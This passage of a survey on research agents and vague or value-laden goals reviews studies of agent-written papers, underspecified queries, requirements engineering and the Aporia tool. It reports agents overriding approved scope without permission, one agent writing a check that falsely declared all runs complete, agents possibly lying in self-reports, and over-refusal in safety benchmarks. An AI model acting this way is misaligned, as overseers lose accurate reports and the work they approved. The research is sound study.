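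The check-ins corrected the researchers' impressions in both directions. In a run on teaching a model artificial concepts, the researcher thought all the agents had stayed focused, but one had decided the public test was uninformative and stopped relying on it. In the second parasitism run, the researcher had written off the whole run, but the check-ins showed stretches of real work. One agent that restarted with an empty memory began collecting data from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, but stopped as soon as it lost first place on the leaderboard.

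A check-in is still a self-report, and the team warns that a model can lie in its answers and that nobody should rely on them too heavily. Even an honest answer may leave out the choice that matters, because an agent can't report a choice it never noticed. For example, an agent counting commits could truthfully say that it was gathering evidence of Claude's influence, and might receive a high score for that answer.

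An agent asked about its real goal may also describe its work in the terms the questioner seems to want. As one reader of the post commented, the hundreds of submissions are a stronger source because they record what the agents did. Comparing the agents' answers with their submissions takes much longer than asking, and belongs in an audit.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no score to raise. In what the team calls a shadow evaluation, the people who wrote the two unpublished papers reviewed the agents' versions as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

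One question was whether people can break down a language model's personality into traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights. The agent had to decide which traits to study, and it picked formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It measured each mainly by counting words from a list. David Africa, one of the original authors, wrote that the traits looked hand-picked and that the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. An established set of personality traits would have been easier to justify. Africa also suspected that the measure was circular. A model trained on cheerful text will probably use more cheerful words, whether or not anything else about it has changed.

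According to the instructions, personality matters for safety because it affects, for example, whether a model takes unauthorized actions. But the agent chose traits that were mostly matters of style, which turned a question about safety into one largely about tone. Its own AI reviewer called the traits "the friendliest possible case".

The other question was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when a model has become "materially" less accurate on new data. What counts as material depends on the use, since a hospital may want a warning much earlier than an online shop. The agent worked mostly with artificial changes to its data. It tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

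Both authors thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. In the personality study, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours.

AI reviewers then raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them in with minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than redesigning the experiments. Nguyen praised the honesty of one of the resulting papers but could not easily tell what mattered in it. Africa found that heavy hedging in the other paper obscured what the agent had done.

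An agent can therefore disclose nearly every limitation and still leave readers unaware of the choice that decided the result. To make that choice clear, the personality paper would have needed to state near the top that its findings held for five style traits and not for the larger set.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had spent months on their own solutions and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them toward negative results. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. A repeat of the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol found a dataset with real changes but otherwise failed in similar ways. These results describe models from mid-2026.

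### Newer models and conditions set in advance

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and said what each would have to show to succeed. An AI model turned their answers into detailed instructions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to these. The agents saw all the conditions for success before they started.

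So people set the standard, but the agents often had to decide what evidence would meet it. About half the tasks have no single metric. In one of these, the agent must work out which experiment would show how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

None of the 135 submissions passed, partly because each had to meet every condition. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting about 84% of the research-specific criteria and passing every integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. Six of the nine agents had no paper that passed every integrity check. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead may be somewhat inflated.

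The newer agents still had some of the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues had described. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs. In 34, the agent recognized that it had not met a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or continued with a weaker solution. In 21, it replaced required work without permission, using fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective.

Lee and colleagues note that cutting scope is often sensible in research. But these scientists had already said what they wanted, so an agent that narrowed the objective overrode an approved choice rather than filling a gap in the instructions.

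Agents also set their own standards for when they had finished. Claude Fable 5 planned a group of experiments at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing results against this schedule. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let agents choose the research question itself. Over 13 development runs, small changes to the instructions coincided with large changes in topic. One model proposed four questions about AI or research practice when the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers, but none when they named researchers and practitioners in computer science. After Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of the model's 15 proposals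 were about such problems.

Other parts of the instructions changed too, so these runs are not controlled experiments. One run suggests that an agent can take its topic from a detail unrelated to the goal. Its instructions limited the available resources, and seven of its 15 proposals concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. A person who mentions a storage limit probably doesn't expect it to affect the choice of research topic.

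## Research reports from incomplete questions

A deep research agent answers a question by searching the literature, reading what it finds and writing a long report with citations. People often use one for subjects they don't know well, which makes it hard to ask a precise question. Someone who has never met a technical term can't include it, so the agent has to work out what they meant. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a method they call UNDERSPEC-DR to test how well agents handle imprecise questions.

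### What people leave out

To find out which details people omit, Wen and colleagues asked three junior researchers in engineering, computing and construction science to use an agent called DR Tulu in their own work for two weeks. When a report wasn't what they wanted, the researchers rewrote their query until they were satisfied with the result. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query contained information that the first one lacked.

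Two authors sorted the missing information by type. Scope, meaning the time, place, population or field, was missing in 45% of the 176 pairs. Precise terminology was missing in 37%, and preferences, such as the criteria for comparing options or the format of the answer, in 33%. About a fifth of the pairs lacked more than one of these. The figures don't show how often people ask incomplete questions, because participants shared only questions that had failed at the first attempt.

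Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing benchmarks. This produced 1,922 incomplete queries, each matched to a complete one. Of these, 477 lacked scope, 409 used vaguer terms, 150 lacked preferences, and 886 had all of these details removed. To check that the incomplete queries were realistic, the team rewrote its participants' final queries in the same way and asked GPT-4o to distinguish the results from the participants' own first attempts. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, slightly better than guessing. Two of the researchers also read the benchmark variants and corrected some.

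An AI judge scored each answer against the complete query, even if the agent had seen only the incomplete one. The cost of an omission is therefore

average of (score of the answer to the incomplete query − score of the answer to the complete query).

This is a sensible measure of whether people get what they wanted, but a good answer to the question as asked can score badly on it.

### Worse answers with no worse citations

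The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, on ResearchQA, the largest of the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Complete query | No preferences | No scope | Vaguer terms | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.694 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |

The middle columns are only roughly comparable with the first because, for example, a query without a stated scope has no version with the scope removed. The last column covers nearly every query. Across all three benchmarks, removing everything lowered scores by 26% to 65%. That is close to a worst case, since most of the real first queries lacked only one kind of detail.

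The citations did not get measurably worse. With complete queries, 50.5% of the documents DR Tulu cited supported the claims attached to them, compared with 50.9% with everything removed. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 70.9% to 68.8%, which could be due to chance. Tongyi's answers have no explicit citations to check. These rates weren't high even with complete queries, but someone who checked every reference in a report that addressed the wrong question would find no more errors than usual.

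One query was about the advantages and safety of nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug inhaled as a mist to control bleeding, for patients bleeding after a tonsillectomy. DR Tulu's answer scored 0.83. When the query didn't mention the tonsillectomy, the agent mostly discussed patients who cough up blood from the lungs, and its score fell to 0.42. But when "moderate-to-severe" was removed from a question about methotrexate for eczema, the agent still discussed severe cases and kept its perfect score.

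### Asking, assuming and not noticing

Wen and colleagues used a language model to sort the responses to incomplete queries into three categories. In "ask" runs, the agent asked the user for clarification instead of answering. In "assume" runs, it recognized the gap, stated an assumption and went on. In "unaware" runs, it showed no sign of recognizing the gap. The model's labels closely matched the authors' own on the roughly 190 responses they labeled by hand. The table shows the percentages for queries with everything removed, in the order ask / assume / unaware.

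| Benchmark | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with search tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 0.2 / 12.6 / 87.2 | 18.1 / 7.6 / 74.3 | 1.2 / 6.0 / 92.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 / 12.9 / 86.1 | 12.9 / 13.9 / 73.1 | 0.5 / 15.5 / 84.0 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 / 51.0 / 48.0 | 12.6 / 32.6 / 54.7 | 2.0 / 18.0 / 80.0 |

In most runs the agent answered without acknowledging the gap in the question. When it recognized the gap, it usually stated an assumption, although on ResearchQA GPT-5.4 asked more often than it assumed. When only the preferences were removed, DR Tulu and Tongyi never asked about them on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4 asked in at most 2.1% of runs.

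The "assume" figures may overstate how often users learned of an assumption, because the sorting also considered the agent's reasoning, which many people never read. Some commercial products are designed to ask questions. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) describes one, Qwen DeepResearch, that asks the user several questions before it starts, and also found that better questions went with better reports. UNDERSPEC-DR left out closed systems because it needed to see their searches.

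Those searches suggest where the agents got the missing details. Wen and colleagues tried to trace each word of a search to the user's query, an earlier search or a document the agent had already retrieved. They attributed the words they could not trace to what the model had learned in training. With incomplete queries, the share of words from the user fell, and the share of untraced words rose in most comparisons. The agents also switched more often between aspects of a topic and narrowed their searches less.

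The measure itself accounts for part of this shift. If the user doesn't mention tonsils and the agent correctly guesses that the question is about them, the word counts as untraced instead of coming from the user. Still, the agents retrieved more new documents without taking more of their search terms from those documents, which fits Wen and colleagues' view that the models were relying on their own expectations.

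### Why stated assumptions went with worse answers

Surprisingly, in three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent noticed a gap and made an assumption ("assume") lost more quality than runs in which it didn't notice the gap ("unaware"). Wen and colleagues suggest that the queries differed. The gaps an agent misses may be ones it can easily fill correctly, while the gaps it notices may leave it with little idea of what the user wants.

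In one example, a question about the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap its prey became a question about trapping nets in "a fungus". DR Tulu stated that it would interpret the question in terms of two kinds of system, one of them unrelated to trapping. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. No assumption would have been safe, because nothing in the incomplete question indicated the species.

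Testing whether stating assumptions does any harm would require giving agents the same incomplete queries with and without an instruction to state their assumptions. The score would also not measure the main benefit, which is that a reader who sees that the report is about the wrong fungus can correct it in one line. An unstated guess may go unnoticed, yet both reports could earn 0.25.

GPT-5.4 may also have lost points for asking questions, since a response that only asks for clarification can't cover much of a rubric. But this can't explain most of its decline on ResearchQA. Even if every run in which it asked scored zero, the others would average only about 0.26.

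### Why missing preferences cost so little

Preferences are the category closest to values, and removing them hurt scores the least. Average scores changed by less than 0.03 on ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench. On ResearchQA they fell by about 0.1, but only 27 of its queries contained preferences to remove. Based on these results, Wen and colleagues advise users to concentrate on scope and terminology.

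The behavior of the study's own participants suggests otherwise. In a third of the 176 pairs, people who were unhappy with a report added a preference before they were satisfied, so they evidently cared about something that hardly affects the scores.

The preference category is also broad, with format, depth, audience and criteria all listed as examples in the rewriting instructions. Format rarely involves a value judgment, but criteria often do, because they determine which option counts as better. Averaging over both could hide a large effect of missing criteria. The rubrics mainly check whether a report covers certain content, so a report could earn full marks while weighing that content in a way the user would reject.

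Two other studies support this reading. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored reports by their similarity to a target report that reflected one set of choices about coverage and emphasis. Letting agents question a simulated user who had the target report raised scores by an average of 6.39 points out of 100, with improvements in 74.4% of cases and declines in 19.9%. Some of the questions concerned scope, so preferences don't account for the whole gain.

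For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who used an agent that tailors its reports to the reader. The interviews revealed nine kinds of error that the team's AI judges had missed, such as overstating what the user already knew. The judges were no better at predicting whether users would be satisfied than a rule that always guesses the most common answer. UNDERSPEC-DR also relied on an AI judge.

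### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

An agent might fail to ask for clarification because it doesn't see the ambiguity, or because it sees it and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, separated these two causes using 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on which film is meant. GPT-4.1 recognized 75.5% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous, but sought clarification in 0.3% of cases when asked to answer the same questions. The highest clarification rate among ten models was 4.9%.

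The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than these figures suggest. GPT-4.1 also called 51.8% of the clear questions ambiguous, so if it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have made many unnecessary requests. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports a related weakness in logic problems, where models detect that information is missing but underestimate how much.

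Su and Cardie found that models asked for clarification even less often when they received relevant Wikipedia passages along with the question. That is a bad sign for research agents, which routinely collect documents. But the questions were short and had an easy default answer, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Vague goals and missing goals

Tasks with a checkable outcome allow a clearer comparison. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made parts of the instructions vague or removed them. In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file. The vague version is "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file", and the version with no goal gives only the file's location. The team tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. To succeed, an agent had to complete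 the original task within its original restrictions. With full instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

| Change to the instructions | Finished the task | Succeeded | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Restrictions vague | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

A missing goal hurt results more than a vague one, but agents asked about a missing goal more than twice as often. Nobody answered their questions in the experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers. For each run in which the agent asked, they substituted the same system's average result with full instructions. By that estimate, answers would have raised success to 36.6% with a missing goal but only 31.6% with a vague one. "Find the best model" is a vague goal in this sense, since an agent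 can start work on it immediately.

Agents seem to ask mainly when they can't proceed. A missing restriction doesn't stop them from finishing, and they hardly ever asked about one. The success rate of zero overstates their failure, because they broke rules that nobody had told them, and in at least one task the altered request encouraged them to use the forbidden material. But many value-laden choices also don't stop an agent from finishing. For example, the clinic's agent could rank speech recognizers without considering accents.

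In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long office, coding and tool-use tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user about the missing details. They classified each gap by the results of repeated trials. A gap was outcome-critical if every trial failed, divergent if results varied and some trials succeeded, and benign if agents reliably filled it. Their benchmark has 285 of these incomplete tasks.

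Of 100 tool-use variants, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47 without the tool and 78 with it, counting a variant as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The rate also changed with what the agent was told about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 trials when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. So the low rates in UNDERSPEC-DR probably depend partly on the setting, regardless of whether developers train agents to ask.

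Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague wording, such as "the file", could mislead agents more than deleting the detail, because the agents made a confident wrong guess. They discarded variants in which the shortened request had become a different, valid task that agents completed reliably. For instance, without its age limits, "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes a request to find all users, which an agent can do well. Of 233 candidates from the office tasks, 18 were of this kind. These discarded variants are the closest match to the clinic's request, where the agent does competent work on one reading of the goal and nothing fails.

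### Missing facts and undecided values

The tranexamic acid query contains both a gap of fact and a gap of value. Without the words about tonsils, the agent doesn't know which use of the drug the user means. Reading can't settle this because the drug has many uses, but the user can answer "bleeding where?" in a word, and nobody's interests are in dispute. The missing name of the fungus is also a gap of fact, as missing terminology nearly always is.

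The complete query still asks for the "main" advantages, and deciding which ones are main requires a value judgment. Suppose that trying the mist first spares many patients a second operation but delays surgery for a few who need it urgently. Studies can estimate both numbers, but they can't determine how many avoided operations would justify one dangerous delay, and a surgeon, a parent and a hospital manager may disagree. The agent takes a position on that question if it presents the avoided operations as the main advantage and mentions the delays only in passing.

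When a question leaves out its scope, the agent may be missing either a fact or a preference. If the user has children in mind and forgot to say so, the agent is missing a fact. If a hospital wants one rule for all its patients and hasn't considered that children and adults may fare differently, choosing whose results to rely on is a value judgment. A missing preference about format affects only convenience, but missing criteria usually leave the agent to decide what counts as better.

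UNDERSPEC-DR, AM-Bench and LHAW created each gap by deleting or blurring something already written down, so a correct answer always existed. But when the gap is about values, the user may not have decided yet. "Which advantages matter most to you?" is then a poor question, because it doesn't tell the user what depends on the answer. The agent would do better to give its estimates of the avoided operations and the dangerous delays, and ask whether the hospital would accept that trade-off.

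## What requirements engineering found about values in specifications

When a customer asks for software that is "safe" or "easy to use", someone has to turn the request into statements that programmers can build from and testers can check. This work is called requirements engineering, and software developers have done it for decades. Its methods involve writing down the steps between the vague request and a concrete rule, which makes it easier to see which steps depend on a value judgment.

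### Asking why and how

KAOS, one of these methods, starts from the goals in the customer's documents. The analyst finds more general goals by asking why someone wants each goal, and more specific ones by asking how to achieve it. A 2001 tutorial by van Lamsweerde, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, applies this to trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. The documents required each train to stay far enough behind the train in front to avoid hitting it if it stopped suddenly. Asking why leads to the goal of avoiding collisions, and asking how to keep that distance leads to three subgoals that together guarantee it.

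The answers form a tree. At an "and" branch, achieving all the subgoals is enough to achieve the goal above them, and at an "or" branch, any one alternative is enough. The analyst keeps going until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each goal. A goal for the new software is a requirement. A goal for anyone or anything else is an assumption, because the software can't enforce it. The tree is complete if, for every goal *g*,

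*R*, *As*, *D* ⊨ *g*

which means that the requirements *R*, the assumptions *As* and the known facts about the setting *D* together imply *g*. These statements must also not contradict one another, since a contradiction implies everything.

Suppose the clinic's manager asks a research agent to "find out how we can reduce missed appointments". There are at least two reasons to reduce them. Missed appointments waste doctors' time, and patients who miss them go without care. If the manager mainly cares about doctors' time, the clinic could double-book the slots that patients often miss, but if the manager mainly cares about the patients, it could phone them beforehand. Deciding which reason matters more is the first value judgment, and an agent that only asks how to reduce missed appointments will make it without noticing.

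### Obstacles

When people first draft a plan, they tend to assume that everything will go well. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, by van Lamsweerde and Letier, develops obstacle analysis, a method for finding ways the plan could fail. An obstacle *O* obstructs a goal *G* if *O* and the facts about the setting together imply that *G* fails, and if those facts don't rule *O* out.

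Phoning patients works only if the clinic has the right number and the patient understands the caller. An outdated number is an obstacle, which the clinic could resolve in three standard ways. It could prevent the obstacle by checking numbers at every visit, give the job to someone else, such as a nurse who visits patients at home, or weaken the goal and try to reach only the patients whose numbers work. Weakening the goal takes the least effort, but it may leave out the patients who most need care, so choosing it is a second value judgment. An agent could easily make this choice while cleaning its data, by dropping every patient without a valid number.

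### Goals that can only be met to a degree

One can prove that two trains keep their distance, but not that a clinic treats its patients considerately. Mylopoulos, Chung and colleagues introduced softgoals for aims like considerate treatment. A design "satisfices" a softgoal if it achieves the goal within acceptable limits, and each part of the design may help or hinder it.

The analyst works up the tree from the details and labels each softgoal as satisficed, denied, conflicting or undetermined. For example, double-booking lets more patients get an appointment this week, but some will wait when both patients booked for a slot arrive. The analyst therefore labels the softgoal "patients are seen promptly" as conflicting. A question mark shows where a person has to supply the label. A research agent could use the same mark for choices it should take to its principal.

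Labels don't determine which design to choose. In the train example, the analyst marks each link between goals as support or conflict, weak or strong, and uses these weights to compare alternatives. Someone still has to decide whether longer waits are a weak or a strong conflict. In 2001, van Lamsweerde described choosing between alternatives as "by and large an open problem".

### Questions, options and criteria

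A design rationale records why designers chose what they did. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes one notation for it, which has three parts: a question that identifies an issue, the options that could answer it, and the criteria for judging those options.

The clinic has to decide what to do about the slots that patients often miss. Suppose there are 20 of these a week and patients miss half. Double-booking would add a second, reliable patient to each slot. Phoning patients beforehand would lower the share who miss from 50% to 30%.

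| Criterion | No change | Double-book | Phone beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots with no patient | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Original patients who attend | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Slots where two patients arrive | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missed share of all bookings | 50% | 25% (10 of 40) | 30% (6 of 20) |

An agent that takes "reduce missed appointments" literally will look at the last row and recommend double-booking. Double-booking lowers the percentage by adding 20 people who were going to turn up anyway, but it doesn't get any of the absent patients to a doctor. If those patients miss appointments because their bus is unreliable, they will also be the ones who find someone else in their slot when they do arrive.

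The manager still has to decide how many waits are worth one filled slot.

### Finding out what people value

Goal trees work best with aims that people can state, but people often don't mention what they value until something offends them. When 12 software analysts described how they learned about people's values, most said that it "just happened" when they were being perceptive. Novices said they would not usually think about values until a project was in trouble.

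Thew and Sutcliffe developed value-based requirements engineering to give analysts more guidance. The analyst writes down hunches about what each group cares about, using tables of values, motivations and emotions as prompts. The analyst then tests the hunches in interviews and revises the list.

One analyst who tried the method was planning a website where scientists would share details of their research. The analyst expected them to resist, but in interviews most were happy to share. The interviews also revealed an unresolved conflict. The funders considered biological samples from their projects public property, while the researchers worried about revealing results before publication. The analyst took the conflict to the project's steering committee. An agent that acted on the analyst's initial expectation would have designed the site around a reluctance that most of the scientists didn't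 have, and would probably have missed the dispute over samples.

This analyst was one of four volunteers who kept diaries while using the method on real projects. They could identify questions and requirements they had changed. Nobody ran the same projects without the method, so the trial can't show whether the resulting software was better.

Many other methods exist, and Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, found 51 in work published up to 2020. Most apply to requirements and design, and few to writing or testing code. Only 14 have supporting software. Developers can use a method that stops at the design stage to record that privacy matters, but not to check whether the finished program protects it. Shahin and colleagues also cite a review of 134 papers on a related approach that deals mainly with economic value. Most of those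 papers proposed solutions without validating them.

### Farming apps in Bangladesh

In *Human Values in Mobile App Development* (2021), Shams, Shahin and colleagues studied whether farming apps in Bangladesh reflect the values of the women who use them. They interviewed 13 people who had worked on such apps and held four focus groups with a total of 20 women farmers. The interviewees and farmers named 22 values that the apps should reflect. Shams and colleagues classified 15 as present in existing apps and 7 as missing.

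One focus group complained that the apps had no information on the crop diseases common in the flood-prone areas where these women lived. Shams and colleagues classified this as a missing value, safety, which only the farmers raised. The developers and the farmers agreed on 4 of the 15 values that were present: independence, learning, simplicity and unity with nature. An agent that consulted only the developers would have got a different list of values.

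The counts are weak measurements. A value was "present" if at least one participant thought so and nobody disagreed, so one favorable remark could be enough. The charity Oxfam selected the farmers from 200 women whom local organizations had trained to use the apps, which leaves out women who couldn't use them at all. Shams and colleagues also collected 14 strategies for handling values better, such as making someone on the team responsible for them. Nine of the interviewees commented on the strategies and agreed with most, but nobody used them to build an app and see whether it served farmers better.

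A larger survey shows the limits of asking about values in general terms. Shams, Shahin and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Bangladeshi Female Farmers' Values for Agriculture Mobile Applications Development*, had 193 women farmers rate short descriptions of people with different values. Conformity and security came out as most important, and power, pleasure and stimulation as least. A developer who read that security matters to these women could respond with better passwords, because floods and crop disease came up only in a conversation about the apps themselves.

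### A rare check against what people did

Nearly all this work proposes methods or records what people say they value. In *Investigating the potential impact of values on requirements and software engineering*, Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues (2021) also compared a value analysis with how many people used the software. They examined two versions of the British health service's Covid-19 contact-tracing app. The first sent personal details and contacts to a central database, and the second did not.

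Their analysis favored the second version, mainly for privacy. About 20% of people had taken up the first version, against a target of 60%, and early reports put downloads of the second at about 35%. The change was in the predicted direction, but the first version also had technical trouble detecting nearby phones, and when the researchers scored it, they already knew it had failed. They had also worked out what each value implied for the design without asking users. They concluded that values clarified the design choices but couldn't explain why people accepted or rejected the apps, and that one also has to consider what each person would gain and lose by using them.

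Uptake is an imperfect test, since people may download a useful app even though it violates their values, or ignore one that respects them. The evidence supports using these methods to find questions that a developer or an agent would otherwise miss, but there is very little evidence that the finished systems serve people better.

### Aporia and its yes-or-no questions

Coding agents have made the old problem more pressing because they fill the gaps in a request and write the program before anyone discusses the choices involved. Kasibatla and colleagues built Aporia, an extension for a popular code editor, to let programmers make these decisions themselves. After the programmer states a goal, an agent asks yes-or-no questions, each with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. Aporia saves the answers in a list called the Decision Bank, which the programmer can edit at any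 time. For each decision, it also writes tests that check whether the finished program follows it.

In one example, a programmer called Nikos is building a website for conference paper submissions and wants to restrict who can see what. Aporia asks whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. The question reminds Nikos that he wants double-blind review, which also hides authors' identities from reviewers, so he answers yes and adds this in a comment. An ordinary planning agent might have put single-blind review somewhere in a long plan, and Nikos could have approved it without realizing there was an alternative.

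The choice is value-laden because it affects how fairly the conference treats unknown authors. But Aporia's question didn't mention double-blind review. If Nikos had clicked yes, he would have approved only hiding the reviewers' names. The question helped because it got him to think about the subject, but a less experienced organizer might have just clicked yes.

Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, compared Aporia with Claude Code, which ran on the same model. Each had 25 minutes per tool to add a feature to the conference website. One task was Nikos's, and the other was to help organizers choose reviewers. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules their program followed.

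| | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Described rules that contradicted the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that the programmer didn't mention, per person | 1.71 | 2.57 |

Participants described 10 or 11 rules on average, so the first row means about one wrong belief for every two people using Aporia and a little over one per person using Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when they could open the paper itself.

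The second row is closer to a measure of hidden choices, but that difference could be due to chance. With Aporia, participants also made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to questions, which is unsurprising because the tool is designed to ask questions. The more informative results are that they made about three times as many decisions overall and that nine of the 14 said Aporia had raised points they hadn't considered. Their ratings of mental effort were similar for both tools.

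The study didn't measure whether the decisions were good, and it didn't separate decisions about values from technical ones. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Most participants sometimes skipped the tests, which they found long and hard to check, but they often returned to the Decision Bank. A short list therefore seems to be more useful to them than a precise specification they don't read.

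### Careful review of code, less careful approval of actions

Asking for permission more often won't necessarily help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. The survey covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands, connecting to outside services and reading files that contain passwords.

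Developers who knew about the dangers tended to review agents' actions less carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. People who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

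These are developers' own accounts of their habits, and the actions were not design choices. Still, research agents ask for similar permissions. A manager who lets an agent run an analysis script may not know which patients the script leaves out.

The survey results hint at when a question would be welcome. 57% of the developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical or sensitive code. Those who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were also less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a comparison gives people something concrete to check. For a research agent, the equivalent might be two short versions of the result, one under each option.

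### Questions that appear after the first results

Nikos could decide who should see a paper before any code existed, but in research the most important question may not be apparent at the start. The clinic's manager had no reason to weigh one accent against another until tests showed that the recognizers differed. Even in software, van Lamsweerde notes, goals sometimes emerge late, when someone asks the reason for a technical detail everyone had taken for granted.

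In the study of missed appointments, the first results might show that most absent patients had asked for a different time and been refused. Neither double-booking nor phoning would solve that problem. The agent should then go back to the manager with the original goal, even if it has an approved plan for comparing the two methods.

People may also be unable to say what they want until they face the situation. Thew and Sutcliffe's method was part of a project on software that looks for early signs of dementia in how people use their computers. Of 13 older people who discussed the design, 10 said they couldn't realistically imagine how they would react to a warning. Their answers were still useful for decisions about privacy, but a designer would have been unwise to treat their views on the warnings as final.

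Aporia is less suited to goals that change. Three participants had trouble redirecting it partway through, which Kasibatla and colleagues call premature commitment. It also works best when decisions are separate and a test can check each one, but research decisions tend to depend on one another. If the manager changes the measure of success after a week, the agent may have to repeat every experiment it chose using the old measure. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest linking decisions in a graph that shows which depend on which, and a research agent would probably need such a graph more than a coding agent does.

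Some of the tests would carry over. A program can check that a report gives results for every group of patients or counts the people the agent excluded, but not whether the manager should care more about empty slots or absent patients.

Waiting for results before asking also has a drawback, because the results may influence the answer. In the immigration experiments, agents with opposite beliefs began to diverge once they could see which choices led to which answers, and a human principal may be tempted in the same way. A manager who learns that double-booking is cheap may decide that longer patient waits are acceptable. The agent and the manager can guard against this by agreeing early on what would reopen the question. For example, they might agree that the agent will ask before ranking the options if one of them makes some patients wait longer. The record of each decision should also include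 the results the manager had seen when making it, so that a reader can tell whether the manager chose the rule before or after knowing which option it would favor.

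## What benchmark designers learned about measuring vague qualities

People who build tests of AI models have worked for years with vague words like "reasoning" and "safety", and a research agent that uses one of their tests inherits their decisions about what those words mean. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents some task or ability and that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods.

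### How a word becomes a number

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe it as meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning by having models answer short word problems. Its metric is exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the stored one, and a model's score is the share of problems it answers correctly. A model can therefore get no credit for a problem if it reasons well but slips in the arithmetic, or full credit if it remembers the answer from its training data.

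Measuring "safety" requires more decisions. Suppose a designer sends a model 100 harmful requests and counts the refusals. A model that refuses everything will get a perfect score, so other designers have built benchmarks of over-refusal, which count how often a model refuses harmless requests. Suppose model A refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and 30 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 90 and 5. A answers 8 fewer harmful requests but refuses 25 more harmless ones. If the two kinds of request are equally common, A is better only if answering a harmful request is more than about three times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Anyone who combines the two results into one safety score has to choose how much weight to give each kind of error, just as Anthropic's researchers had to choose how to average benchmarks for their "safety gap".

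### Kinds of construct validity

Psychologists faced similar problems much earlier, when they tried to measure personality. They use several checks of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The table applies each check to a multiple-choice medical exam used to decide whether a chatbot gives good medical advice.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Example |
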